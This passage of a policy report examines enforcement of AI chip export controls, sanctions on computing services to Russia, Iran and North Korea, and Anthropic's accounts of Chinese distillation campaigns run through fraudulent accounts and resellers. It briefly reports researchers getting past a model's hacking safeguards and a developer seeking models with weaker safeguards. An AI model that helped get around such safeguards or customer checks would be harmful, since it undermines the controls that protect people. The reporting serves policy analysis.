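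BIS expects the remote access rule to add roughly a hundred applications a year, about 0.3% of the 2023 total. But each one could require BIS to establish who really controls a cloud company and its tenants. In Megaspeed's case, the government had site visits, an interview with the chief executive and Nvidia's sales records, but after two years it still had not said publicly whether any chips had reached China.

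The government's record on prosecutions is better. The Department of Justice says 17 defendants have been charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration, involving billions of dollars of chips. In the same statement, it reports an eighteen-fold increase in the Commerce Department's export control penalties compared with the Biden administration. That increase covers all kinds of exports, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. The statement also gives no dollar figures, and one or two large settlements could account for much of the increase. Criminal cases probably deter brokers more than they deter Chinese buyers outside the reach of American courts.

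BIS also depends on host governments, because its agents cannot search a building in Johor or seize a Singaporean company's bank records on their own authority. They went to Megaspeed's Singapore office with local law enforcement.

### What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have done

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers or customs, which can cover the same conduct. In early 2025 police arrested nine people over misleading claims about where servers were going. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the machines had gone to Malaysia but nobody yet knew whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

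A larger case concerns Aperia, the first buyer of the Dell servers in Shanghai. Prosecutors have charged five people and six companies. In November 2026 they brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an executive at two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia. According to Tom's Hardware, prosecutors say both companies had grounds to suspect that Aperia had committed a crime involving the servers. The charges do not depend on US export law, so Singapore can bring them without enforcing US policy toward China.

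The Megaspeed inquiry has not gone as far. Singapore is examining whether someone falsely declared Malaysia as the destination of servers that then went elsewhere. According to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had taken Alice Huang in and investigated her, but released her because there was no basis for prosecution. RedState reports that officials held her passport for eight months while they asked the United States for help tracing shipments, and that two people familiar with the case said the officials got little help.

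Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, but not to import them. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports a trade ministry statement that Speedmatrix never received an export permit. Any covered chips it sent abroad after the rule took effect therefore left illegally. But most of its known shipments arrived before then, and exporting those chips before the rule existed would not have broken it. Customs officials are checking, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left Malaysia.

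Taiwan matters because TSMC makes most of the chips there and companies such as Gigabyte build the servers. In June 2025, Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own export control list, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. The list does not cover a server that goes to an unlisted cloud company and ends up in Shanghai. Gigabyte says it is looking into how its servers got there. Neither Taiwan's list nor Malaysia's permit requirement applies when a Chinese customer rents chips that stay in Johor.

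## Bans on computing services to Russia, Iran and North Korea

Before November 2026, US law did not clearly forbid renting computing power to a Chinese company. For Russia, Iran and North Korea, much of the law forbids the service itself. A German cloud company that rents a single AI chip to a Moscow bank without a permit breaks EU law, even if the chip never leaves Frankfurt. (All three countries are also in Country Group D:5, so the US chip rules apply to them too.)

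### The EU ban on AI and high-performance computing

The European Union bans services to Russia mainly through Article 5n of a 2014 regulation. The article's first bans, in force since June 4, 2022, cover accounting, auditing, tax advice, management consulting and public relations, according to the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026).

The EU added computing to the services it bans for Russia in its 19th sanctions package, adopted on October 23, 2025. Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) describes the banned AI services as "access to models or platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference." A separate ban on high-performance computing covers access to machines with graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Both bans have applied since November 25, 2025.

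Together, these bans cover bare machines, managed platforms and finished models. A Russian developer therefore can't avoid them by moving its training job to a managed platform, as a Chinese developer would be able to do under the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act. The bans also set no minimum amount of computing power, whereas the US remote access rule starts at about 758 H100s.

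The EU ban covers two kinds of customer, the Russian government and organizations established in Russia, according to Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia*. It does not cover a private individual in Moscow who uses a European chatbot. A Russian company's subsidiary in Kazakhstan is not a banned customer either, although the US headquarters test would cover it. But the EU ban extends to indirect supply, so the provider has to find out whether the computing power is really for a banned customer, and may not serve the subsidiary if it is.

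EU sanctions bind EU companies and anyone doing business in the EU, but not an Indian or Chinese cloud company that serves Russia from its own data centers. Since 2024, EU parent companies have had to make their best efforts to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions, a weaker duty than a ban.

The Council of the EU's *Verordnung (EU) 2025/2033 des Rates* (2025), the German text of the regulation, justifies the ban by saying that these services strengthen Russia's technological capabilities. It lets national authorities permit exceptions for purposes such as humanitarian aid, support for democracy in Russia and civilian nuclear safety. They can also permit services used only by a Russian company that a firm from the EU or a partner country owns or controls. The law firm Willkie notes that EU companies need this permission even to serve their own Russian subsidiaries. None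 of the exceptions would normally cover a Russian-owned company training a commercial model.

The EU now also requires prior authorization for any service to the Russian government that is still legal, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025). This would include ordinary web hosting for a ministry.

The Commission published guidance on the new categories in January 2026, as Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* reports. Baker McKenzie's *EU Issues New FAQ Guidance on Nord Stream Transaction Ban* notes that the guidance treats access to hosted AI models as a separate category. Hosting matters because a Russian company that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it in Russia without a service provider.

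Later EU sanctions packages have changed little for AI. The 20th, in April 2026, banned providing managed cybersecurity services to the Russian government and organizations established in Russia, according to DLA Piper's *20th package of EU sanctions against Russia*. The 21st, in July, focused on banks, crypto platforms, ships and refineries, judging by The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions*.

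### The US ban on cloud services for business software

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued a narrower ban for Russia on June 12, 2024, and it took effect on September 12. OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024) forbids Americans to supply IT consultancy and design services to anyone located in Russia. It also forbids them to supply IT support and cloud-based services there, but only for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software.

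Enterprise management software handles tasks such as payroll and inventory, and engineers use design software to draw machine parts. OFAC's *FAQ 1184* states that the ban is meant to disrupt the Russian defense industry's reliance on Western IT systems. A factory that uses American cloud software to design missile parts should lose access to it.

Renting AI chips to train a model is neither of these uses, so on the wording of this ban alone, a Russian start-up could apparently still rent bare machines from an American cloud company, provided the company gave no help with designing the system. Other rules and company decisions prevent much of this. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, has been under full US blocking sanctions since April 2022, so Americans cannot sell it computing power of any kind. The November 2026 rule restricts chips for large rentals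 in foreign data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped taking new cloud customers in Russia in March 2022, more than two years before OFAC acted. The rentals still possible are mainly those by small American providers to Russian customers who are not on a sanctions list.

The ban exempts services to companies in Russia that Americans own or control, and services for software that the Commerce Department has authorized for Russia. It applies to Americans "wherever located", so it covers a US company's foreign branches but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries.

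### What Iranians may use

US sanctions prohibit Americans, and foreign companies they own or control, from exporting any service to Iran unless an exemption or a license allows it. The ban therefore covers renting AI chips to a company in Tehran, even without a rule that mentions AI.

The main exception is for communication. In September 2022, OFAC's *General License D-2* allowed Americans to provide people in Iran with messaging, email, social media, video calls, online games, translation and similar services, along with the cloud services that support them. OFAC issued it to help Iranians get around censorship and surveillance, and wrote most of it into the permanent regulations in May 2024.

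OFAC (2024) explains the limits. The Iranian government may use only services that are free and open to the public. Sanctioned persons are excluded even if they are not named on any list. An American company may not host the website of a business located in Iran, and payroll software does not count as communication. Americans also may not send Iranians a laptop with an "adjusted peak performance" above one weighted teraflop. That measure counts 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, but an H100 still scores at least ten times the limit.

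An Iranian student can therefore use an American translation service that runs on a large AI model. The license does not clearly cover renting the machines to train such a model. It does allow cloud services that support permitted communication, so an Iranian developer of a chat app might argue that it covers training the app's translation feature. That argument would stretch the license, and a cautious provider would ask OFAC first.

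Cloud companies often serve Iranians indirectly, through their customers. Suppose a Canadian company runs a VPN, which hides what its users do online, on an American cloud and has subscribers in Iran. OFAC expects the American provider to check that the Canadian company is not under sanctions and that a VPN is a permitted service, using information it has in the ordinary course of business. It does not generally expect the provider to investigate the subscribers. If the Canadian company sold payroll software to Iran instead, the provider would have to consider whether its own support was illegal. These requirements are much less strict than the remote access rule.

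North Korea gets little of this leniency. A US executive order of March 2016 bans exporting any services to the country, with exceptions mostly for activities such as aid work, mail and official missions.

| Ban | Who has to comply | Customers cut off | Computing services covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Russia | EU companies and nationals, and business done in the EU | The government and organizations established in Russia | AI services, high-performance and quantum computing |
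| US, Russia | Americans and anyone supplying from the US | Anyone located in Russia | Cloud services for two types of business software; IT consultancy and design |
| US, Iran | The same, plus foreign companies that Americans own or control | Iran and its government | All, except mainly services for communication |
| US, North Korea | Americans and anyone supplying from the US | North Korea | All, with few exceptions |

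The EU has extended some of its service restrictions to Belarus as well, according to Steptoe.

### What went wrong at SAP and Microsoft

US agencies have penalized several companies for supplying software and online services to sanctioned countries. None of the best-known cases involves AI training, but they show how prohibited customers get access to computing services.

SAP, a German software company, agreed in April 2021 to pay more than $8 million to three US agencies, including about $2.1 million to OFAC for 190 apparent violations. From about 2011 to 2017, some 2,360 people in Iran used cloud services run by companies that SAP had bought. SAP knew from its checks before and after the purchases that these companies had weak sanctions controls, but let them keep operating separately.

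SAP and its partners also released software, upgrades or patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times. SAP did not check where download requests came from, although internal audits had warned about this since 2006. Doing so would have been cheap and would probably have stopped most of the downloads, since the users were not hiding their location. Most of the software went to 14 companies that SAP's resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia knew were fronts for Iranian owners, which SAP could not have learned from its own customer records.

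Microsoft's case, settled in April 2023, was mainly about resellers and ownership. Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million for 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, and its combined penalty from OFAC and the Commerce Department was more than $3.3 million. Most of the violations involved sanctioned Russian companies or customers in Crimea. Microsoft sold through intermediaries that did not always tell it who the final customer was. Its screening missed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, and subsidiaries owned by sanctioned companies but not on the sanctions list themselves. Microsoft also failed to combine information it held in different databases, such as an address and a tax number.

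Better software would not have prevented every violation. After Microsoft rejected one sanctioned customer's subsidiary, employees in Microsoft's Russian office used a false name to put the orders through. Sales staff at a cloud company face the same temptation to get around a rejection when a customer offers to rent an entire data center for five years.

The crypto exchange Kraken tried to stop people in sanctioned countries from opening accounts, but did not block them from trading once they had accounts. OFAC found 826 transactions by people who appeared to be in Iran, and Kraken settled for about $362,000 in November 2022. A cloud company that checks a customer's location only when it signs the contract would have the same problem.

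Even constant location checks fail if the customer connects through a computer in a permitted country. North Korean IT workers used stolen identities to get jobs at more than 300 US companies. Christina Chapman kept laptops from American employers at her home in Arizona so that the workers could control them from abroad while appearing to connect from Arizona. A US court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. A customer renting thousands of chips can afford a computer in a permitted location such as Dubai, so the provider's best chance of recognizing it is to find out who owns the company and who is paying.

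### Penalties do not give a rate of evasion

These cases show that providers breach service bans and that US agencies can punish them, even a German company like SAP. We don't know what share of attempts succeed, because nobody counted the ones that failed. The 2,360 Iranian users of SAP's cloud services might have been nearly everyone in Iran who tried to use them, or only a small part.

SAP, Microsoft and Kraken also reported themselves. The cases therefore come from companies that looked for violations and disclosed them, and omit providers that never looked or kept quiet about what they found. Penalties could rise because more companies broke the rules, more confessed or investigators had more time. Test purchases from a random sample of cloud companies, by people posing as Russian customers, would give a better estimate of the violation rate than counting settlements.

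The newer bans are also too recent for a lack of penalties to mean much. SAP's violations ended in 2017 and Microsoft's in 2019, and each settlement came about four years later. At that pace, the first penalties for breaching the EU's computing ban would appear around 2029. European cases could take more or less time, since national authorities handle them.

The penalties' deterrent effect is also unclear. OFAC could have fined Microsoft just over $400 million. It settled for less than 1% of that, or about a quarter of the $12 million in sales involved, partly because Microsoft had reported the violations itself. SAP spent more than $27 million fixing its controls, over three times what it paid in penalties. For a large company, the cost of an investigation and the publicity probably matter more than the fine. A small reseller with few US assets has less to fear from any of these.

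### AI computing power in the three countries

Russia has by far the most AI computing power of the three, though very little compared with China. In November 2021, three supercomputers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, were among the fastest in the country. Together they had about 3,800 A100 chips, or some 1,200 H100-equivalents. Sberbank had several hundred more A100s in its newest machine.

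The largest reported addition to Russia's computing power came through India. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024 for about $300 million, or $270,000 each. Each server holds eight AI chips, and the price is plausible for a server full of H100s. If all the chips were H100s, there would be nearly 8,900 of them, with more than seven times the computing power of Yandex's three machines. Running together at half their maximum speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But the report was based on trade records, and nobody has shown that the servers ended up in one cluster.

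Russian developers train large models. In November 2025, Sberbank released GigaChat 3 Ultra, which it says it trained from scratch. The model has 702 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. Russia's known chips are enough to train a model of this class, but far too few to train a 2026 frontier model.

The EU ban probably took little computing power away from Russia. Yandex's Dutch parent kept the company's Finnish data center when it sold the Russian business in 2024, more than a year before the ban. The big American cloud companies had stopped taking new Russian customers even earlier. The ban probably matters more for blocking Russia's access to Europe's growing supply of AI chips than for ending existing rentals.

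Little is publicly known about whether Russian developers rent chips from Chinese companies. Around the end of 2024, President Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI, but the order is not evidence that China supplied any computing power. Chinese models have clearly helped Russian developers, however. T-Bank, a Russian bank, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, which avoided most of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

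Iran's publicly known machines are tiny by comparison. In May 2021 the government unveiled Simorgh, a 0.56-petaflop supercomputer. Supercomputer speeds normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, in which eight or nine H100s have the same peak speed. Simorgh is too old to serve as an estimate of Iran's total computing power, and smuggled or military chips would not be announced. In June 2023 OFAC sanctioned Arvan Cloud, an Iranian cloud provider, for helping the government censor the internet, along with a related company in the United Arab Emirates. An Iranian customer could rent foreign computing power through a similar company in Dubai, and a provider that checked only the address would miss the connection to Iran.

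Estimates for North Korea would be close to guesswork. The researcher Hyuk Kim reviewed North Korean work on AI for the website 38 North in January 2024 and found that some of the scientists had worked with colleagues abroad, including in China. Joint research could give them access to a Chinese university's machines, but it is not evidence of a large training run. The laptop scheme is better evidence of what North Korea can do, because North Koreans worked on American computers for months despite a total ban on services.

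## AI companies' bans on Chinese-controlled customers

Much like cloud companies under the remote access rule, the companies that host the leading American models have to recognize customers controlled from China, including those that return under another name. Anthropic, one of the companies hosting these models, has published counts of the accounts and requests involved.

### Ownership, location and monitoring

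Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Chinese companies kept buying access through subsidiaries in other countries, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any organization whose ownership structure puts it under the control of an unsupported region (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*). This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

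Anthropic's main reason for barring companies majority-owned by Chinese entities is that Chinese law can compel companies, wherever they operate, to share data or help the intelligence services. It also has a commercial reason, since the barred companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The rule applies to customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) puts the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

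OpenAI's restrictions depend more on where a customer is located than on who owns it. In June 2024 it told developers in China that it would block their access to its API, which lets software send requests to its models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools*. But Chinese-owned companies elsewhere could still be customers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they were selling AI access to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to China's military, but the sales were legal, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

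OpenAI said that it serves Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor them and detect distillation, and that a company's origin is not the only factor. Google pointed to its terms of use, which forbid distillation, and conceded that customers can easily get around geographic limits. Anthropic admitted that its stricter ban was hard to enforce. These replies appear in InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report.

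The month before, OpenAI had suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. Anthropic, which banned Alibaba as a customer, also came to accuse it of distillation. Alibaba had been an open customer of OpenAI, so OpenAI knew which accounts to close.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) contains the first detailed figures. It reports that three Chinese developers made over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 700 exchanges per account.

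In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. The campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed new campaigns to seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
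|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Not given |
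| SenseTime | Not named | Not given | Not given |

The September figure for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two should not be added.

All three developers named in February were named again in September. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as in the entire campaign reported in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the February bans evidently had little lasting effect. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

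These counts are Anthropic's own, and it has an interest in them because it competes with the accused companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls. It also argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress does not show that the controls are failing, because much of that progress came from American models. But other companies have given similar accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had gotten around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models.

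The totals are probably more reliable than the split between developers, because some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as several customers were using the same reseller. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it noticed, so the figures don't give an evasion rate, and neither do the penalties for breaching service bans.

### How Anthropic traced the campaigns

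Customers collecting training data use a model differently from those who just want answers. Anthropic saw hundreds of accounts send variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

Technical data attached to the requests helped to trace them to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Timing helped to identify MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, and the campaign fitted the company's public product plans. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own services.

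Almost all of this evidence came from what customers did after opening accounts, when sign-up checks had already failed to stop them. A customer who wanted only a few thousand answers would have left much less evidence.

### The accused companies' replies

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June letter. Moonshot had rejected the White House's allegation that it distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. The campaigns that Anthropic described in September mostly targeted its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable, so they are only weak evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable.

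China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller response, saying that the American accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the ministry denied the practice while also defending it as common in both countries. The two positions are compatible if Chinese companies distill only with permission, but the ministry did not say that. Its statement responded to the Kimi K3 dispute and came before Anthropic published the September figures.

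### The market for resold access

Besides developers planning distillation, students, professors and programmers in China buy access to American models through resellers, which open accounts under false identities and forward their customers' requests. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes prices 70% to 90% below the official ones. Resellers keep prices low partly by exploiting free trials, splitting one subscription among several users, or secretly substituting a cheaper model. Some also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers.

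A developer that buys conversations with a model does not need an account, so an account ban does not stop it. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought conversations this way. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it exists to collect training data.

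Anthropic can require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. But some resellers recruit people in poor countries to pass the checks for them. Uren concludes that the market is too profitable for anything short of an outright ban to do it much damage, and thinks penalties against particular Chinese companies are more likely to work.

### How much computing power distillation replaces

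Anthropic computed every answer in these campaigns on chips it rents, so distillation is a way of using American compute remotely. Training on the answers replaces part of post-training but not pretraining, so the developer still needs a strong model to start from. Anthropic says distillation takes a fraction of the computing power of independent development but doesn't give a number.

It also argues that distillation on a large scale requires advanced chips, so that chip controls limit it. A rough calculation makes this doubtful. Suppose Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, or about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens in all. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them once, at six operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters, would take

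6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations.

That is 2% of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3. A cluster of 758 H100s, just large enough to trigger the remote access rule, could do this training in under three days at 40% utilization. The average length of an exchange is a guess, but exchanges ten times as long would still need less than a month. Developers also use Claude to write and grade tasks for further training, which takes more of their own computing power.

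Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly saved some inference compute by forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. That is far fewer than a popular service would handle in that time, so the main purpose was probably to collect training data.

### The Commerce Department's letter

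The US government itself restricted access to two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic had released them on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected security partners.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license before giving either model to any foreign country or any "foreign person", including people inside the United States. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believes the cause was a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models could also find those flaws. Hoefer (2026),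 in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible cause, a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised that report.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A French engineer in Boston, for example, is hard to distinguish from other subscribers there. The restriction would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of the two models, but only by cutting off all their American users too.

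The government then withdrew the requirement in two steps. Tech Policy Press reported that on June 26 Lutnick lifted it for listed organizations using Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. On June 30 he lifted it entirely for both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

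The letter's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Lutnick applied a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries to foreigners from every country. Inside the United States, showing something to a foreigner counts as an export only if it "releases" technology or source code, and a person who queries a model never sees its parameters. The government could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology anyway, but the same regulations exempt compiled programs from the release rule even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

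One company sued over the letter on June 23. The withdrawal a week later left the legal question open. Congress could still settle it by deciding whether a remote access law should cover software services.

### How far the experience applies to rented clusters

Access to a model is much easier to replace than access to a cluster. A reseller can open another account cheaply in minutes. A tenant who loses a large cluster has to find one of the few companies with thousands of suitable chips to spare, negotiate a contract that usually runs for years, and perhaps pay 30% upfront again.

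Requests to a model are also easier to split up than a training run. A developer can send requests just as well through 3,500 accounts as through one, but it cannot assemble a frontier cluster from hundreds of small rentals under different names. It could spread inference across such rentals, so the account bans are a better guide to what would happen with rentals for inference than with rentals for training.

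Partial enforcement is also more effective against chip rentals than against distillation. Anthropic found in its research that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of Alibaba's requests, 15 million would still have got through, nearly as many as all three developers together made in the campaigns reported in February. Blocking 90% of a developer's chip rentals would leave it with a tenth of the rented computing power.

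In other respects, cloud companies are worse placed than Anthropic to catch disguised customers. Anthropic can read the requests sent to its models, while a company that rents out bare machines normally cannot see what its tenants run. Anthropic also has a strong reason to catch a customer that is copying its product, whereas a cloud company may need the disguised customer's rent to repay the loan on its chips.

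Customers of both AI developers and data centers will look for the most lenient supplier. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. A tenant refused by one data center can also try others, but the remote access rule at least applies to every foreign data center that needs new Nvidia chips, whereas each AI developer sets its own policy on customers.

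## Ways to check who is using a cluster and for what

Anthropic can study what its customers send to its models, but a company that rents out bare machines has to rely on identity documents, bills and physical measurements. The November 2026 rule directs chip sellers to ask how a data center checks its customers, so the rule's effectiveness depends largely on what those checks can detect.

### Identity and ownership

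*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies that supply computing power be required to identify their customers, as banks have been for decades. This know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations, initially about the number used to train GPT-4 at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into operations and see when the customer is approaching the threshold.

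The customer would hand over its incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and personal details of the people who own or control it. The provider would compare these with government registers, ask what the computing power is for, and look into any company that sublets it. It would also report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile. Some warning signs are easy to check, such as a place on the Entity List. Others take judgment, such as funding from an unclear source, a board with significant ties to a country of concern, or large flows of data to or from one. (The engineers who carried their hard drives to Malaysia by plane would not have set off that last one.)

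Egan and Heim wanted the scheme mainly to show the government who was training large models. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of the cloud and suggested refusing only companies on the Entity List. Some later designs are stricter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log all usage under verified identities and bar unverified users from exceeding a threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, if BIS wrote rules under the Remote Access Security Act, providers would have to verify that both their buyers and the end users were unrestricted or licensed.

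There seems to be no published test of how often such checks catch a disguised cloud customer. The banks' experience is only moderately encouraging. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. By 2022 US financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on complying with financial crime rules, and shell companies were still a problem. A scheme for computing power would cost far less because it would cover few customers, but those customers can afford a convincing front. Megaspeed, for example, passed Nvidia's ownership check.

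### A screening example

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms if most customers are innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that cloud companies have 1,000 large customers, of which 50 are covered companies or fronts for them. A check that catches 90% of the 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would correctly flag 45 customers and wrongly flag about 48.

| | Customers | Flagged | Not flagged |
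|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Not covered | 950 | About 47 | About 903 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 92 | About 908 |

The check classifies 95% of customers correctly, but about half of the customers it flags are innocent, because only 50 of the 1,000 customers are covered. If only five were covered, more than 90% of the flagged customers would be innocent.

A flag is therefore a good reason to ask for bank records, but not to cancel a contract. If investigators ran a second check with the same error rates on the 92 flagged customers, they would flag about 40 of the covered ones again and only two or three of the others. But this works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A well-made front company will pass every check that relies on company registers, so it makes more sense to combine ownership papers with records of how the customer pays and what it uses.

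The five customers that the first check missed could also account for most of the computing power, because a company that wants 50,000 chips can spend much more on hiding than one that wants 1,000.

### Bills and usage records

Heim and colleagues sorted the information cloud companies hold according to how easily a customer can falsify it. Names, addresses, payment cards and IP addresses are fairly easy to fake, but the number of chips and the hours of use are nearly impossible to fake because the provider assigns the machines itself. Providers also measure power use and traffic between machines to keep the hardware healthy, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer could change those patterns by rewriting its program, but this would probably make the program somewhat slower.

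A bill is enough to put an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, they can perform at most

2,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

At a more realistic 40% utilization, the total is 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider therefore knows that no training run on those machines used more than about 10²⁵, but it cannot tell from the bill whether the customer trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones or ran a chatbot. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting.

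Counting chips is mostly enough for the US remote access rule. The limit depends on the computing power available to covered companies, whatever they use it for, so a provider that knows who its customers are only has to add up their chips. The type of work does matter for the recommendation-system exemption, and it would also matter if BIS licensed some rentals for inference only.

### Telling training from inference

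Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because the software also has to work backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. In a large training run, the chips' power use rises and falls in a regular cycle as they alternate between computing and exchanging results. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as keeping thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas the load from inference varies more randomly.

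Three studies used these differences to recognize training without looking at code or data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, which record measures such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center. Their software looks for the rhythm of the training steps, about one per second, and tracks it as it drifts.

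| Study | Evidence | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy; wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work | Caught 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | Caught 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data | Caught at least 96% of training, with 1% false alarms | Caught 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

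These results are better than those Heim and colleagues had in 2024, when the best comparable figure was 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to evade detection. They thought a 5% error rate might already be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator.

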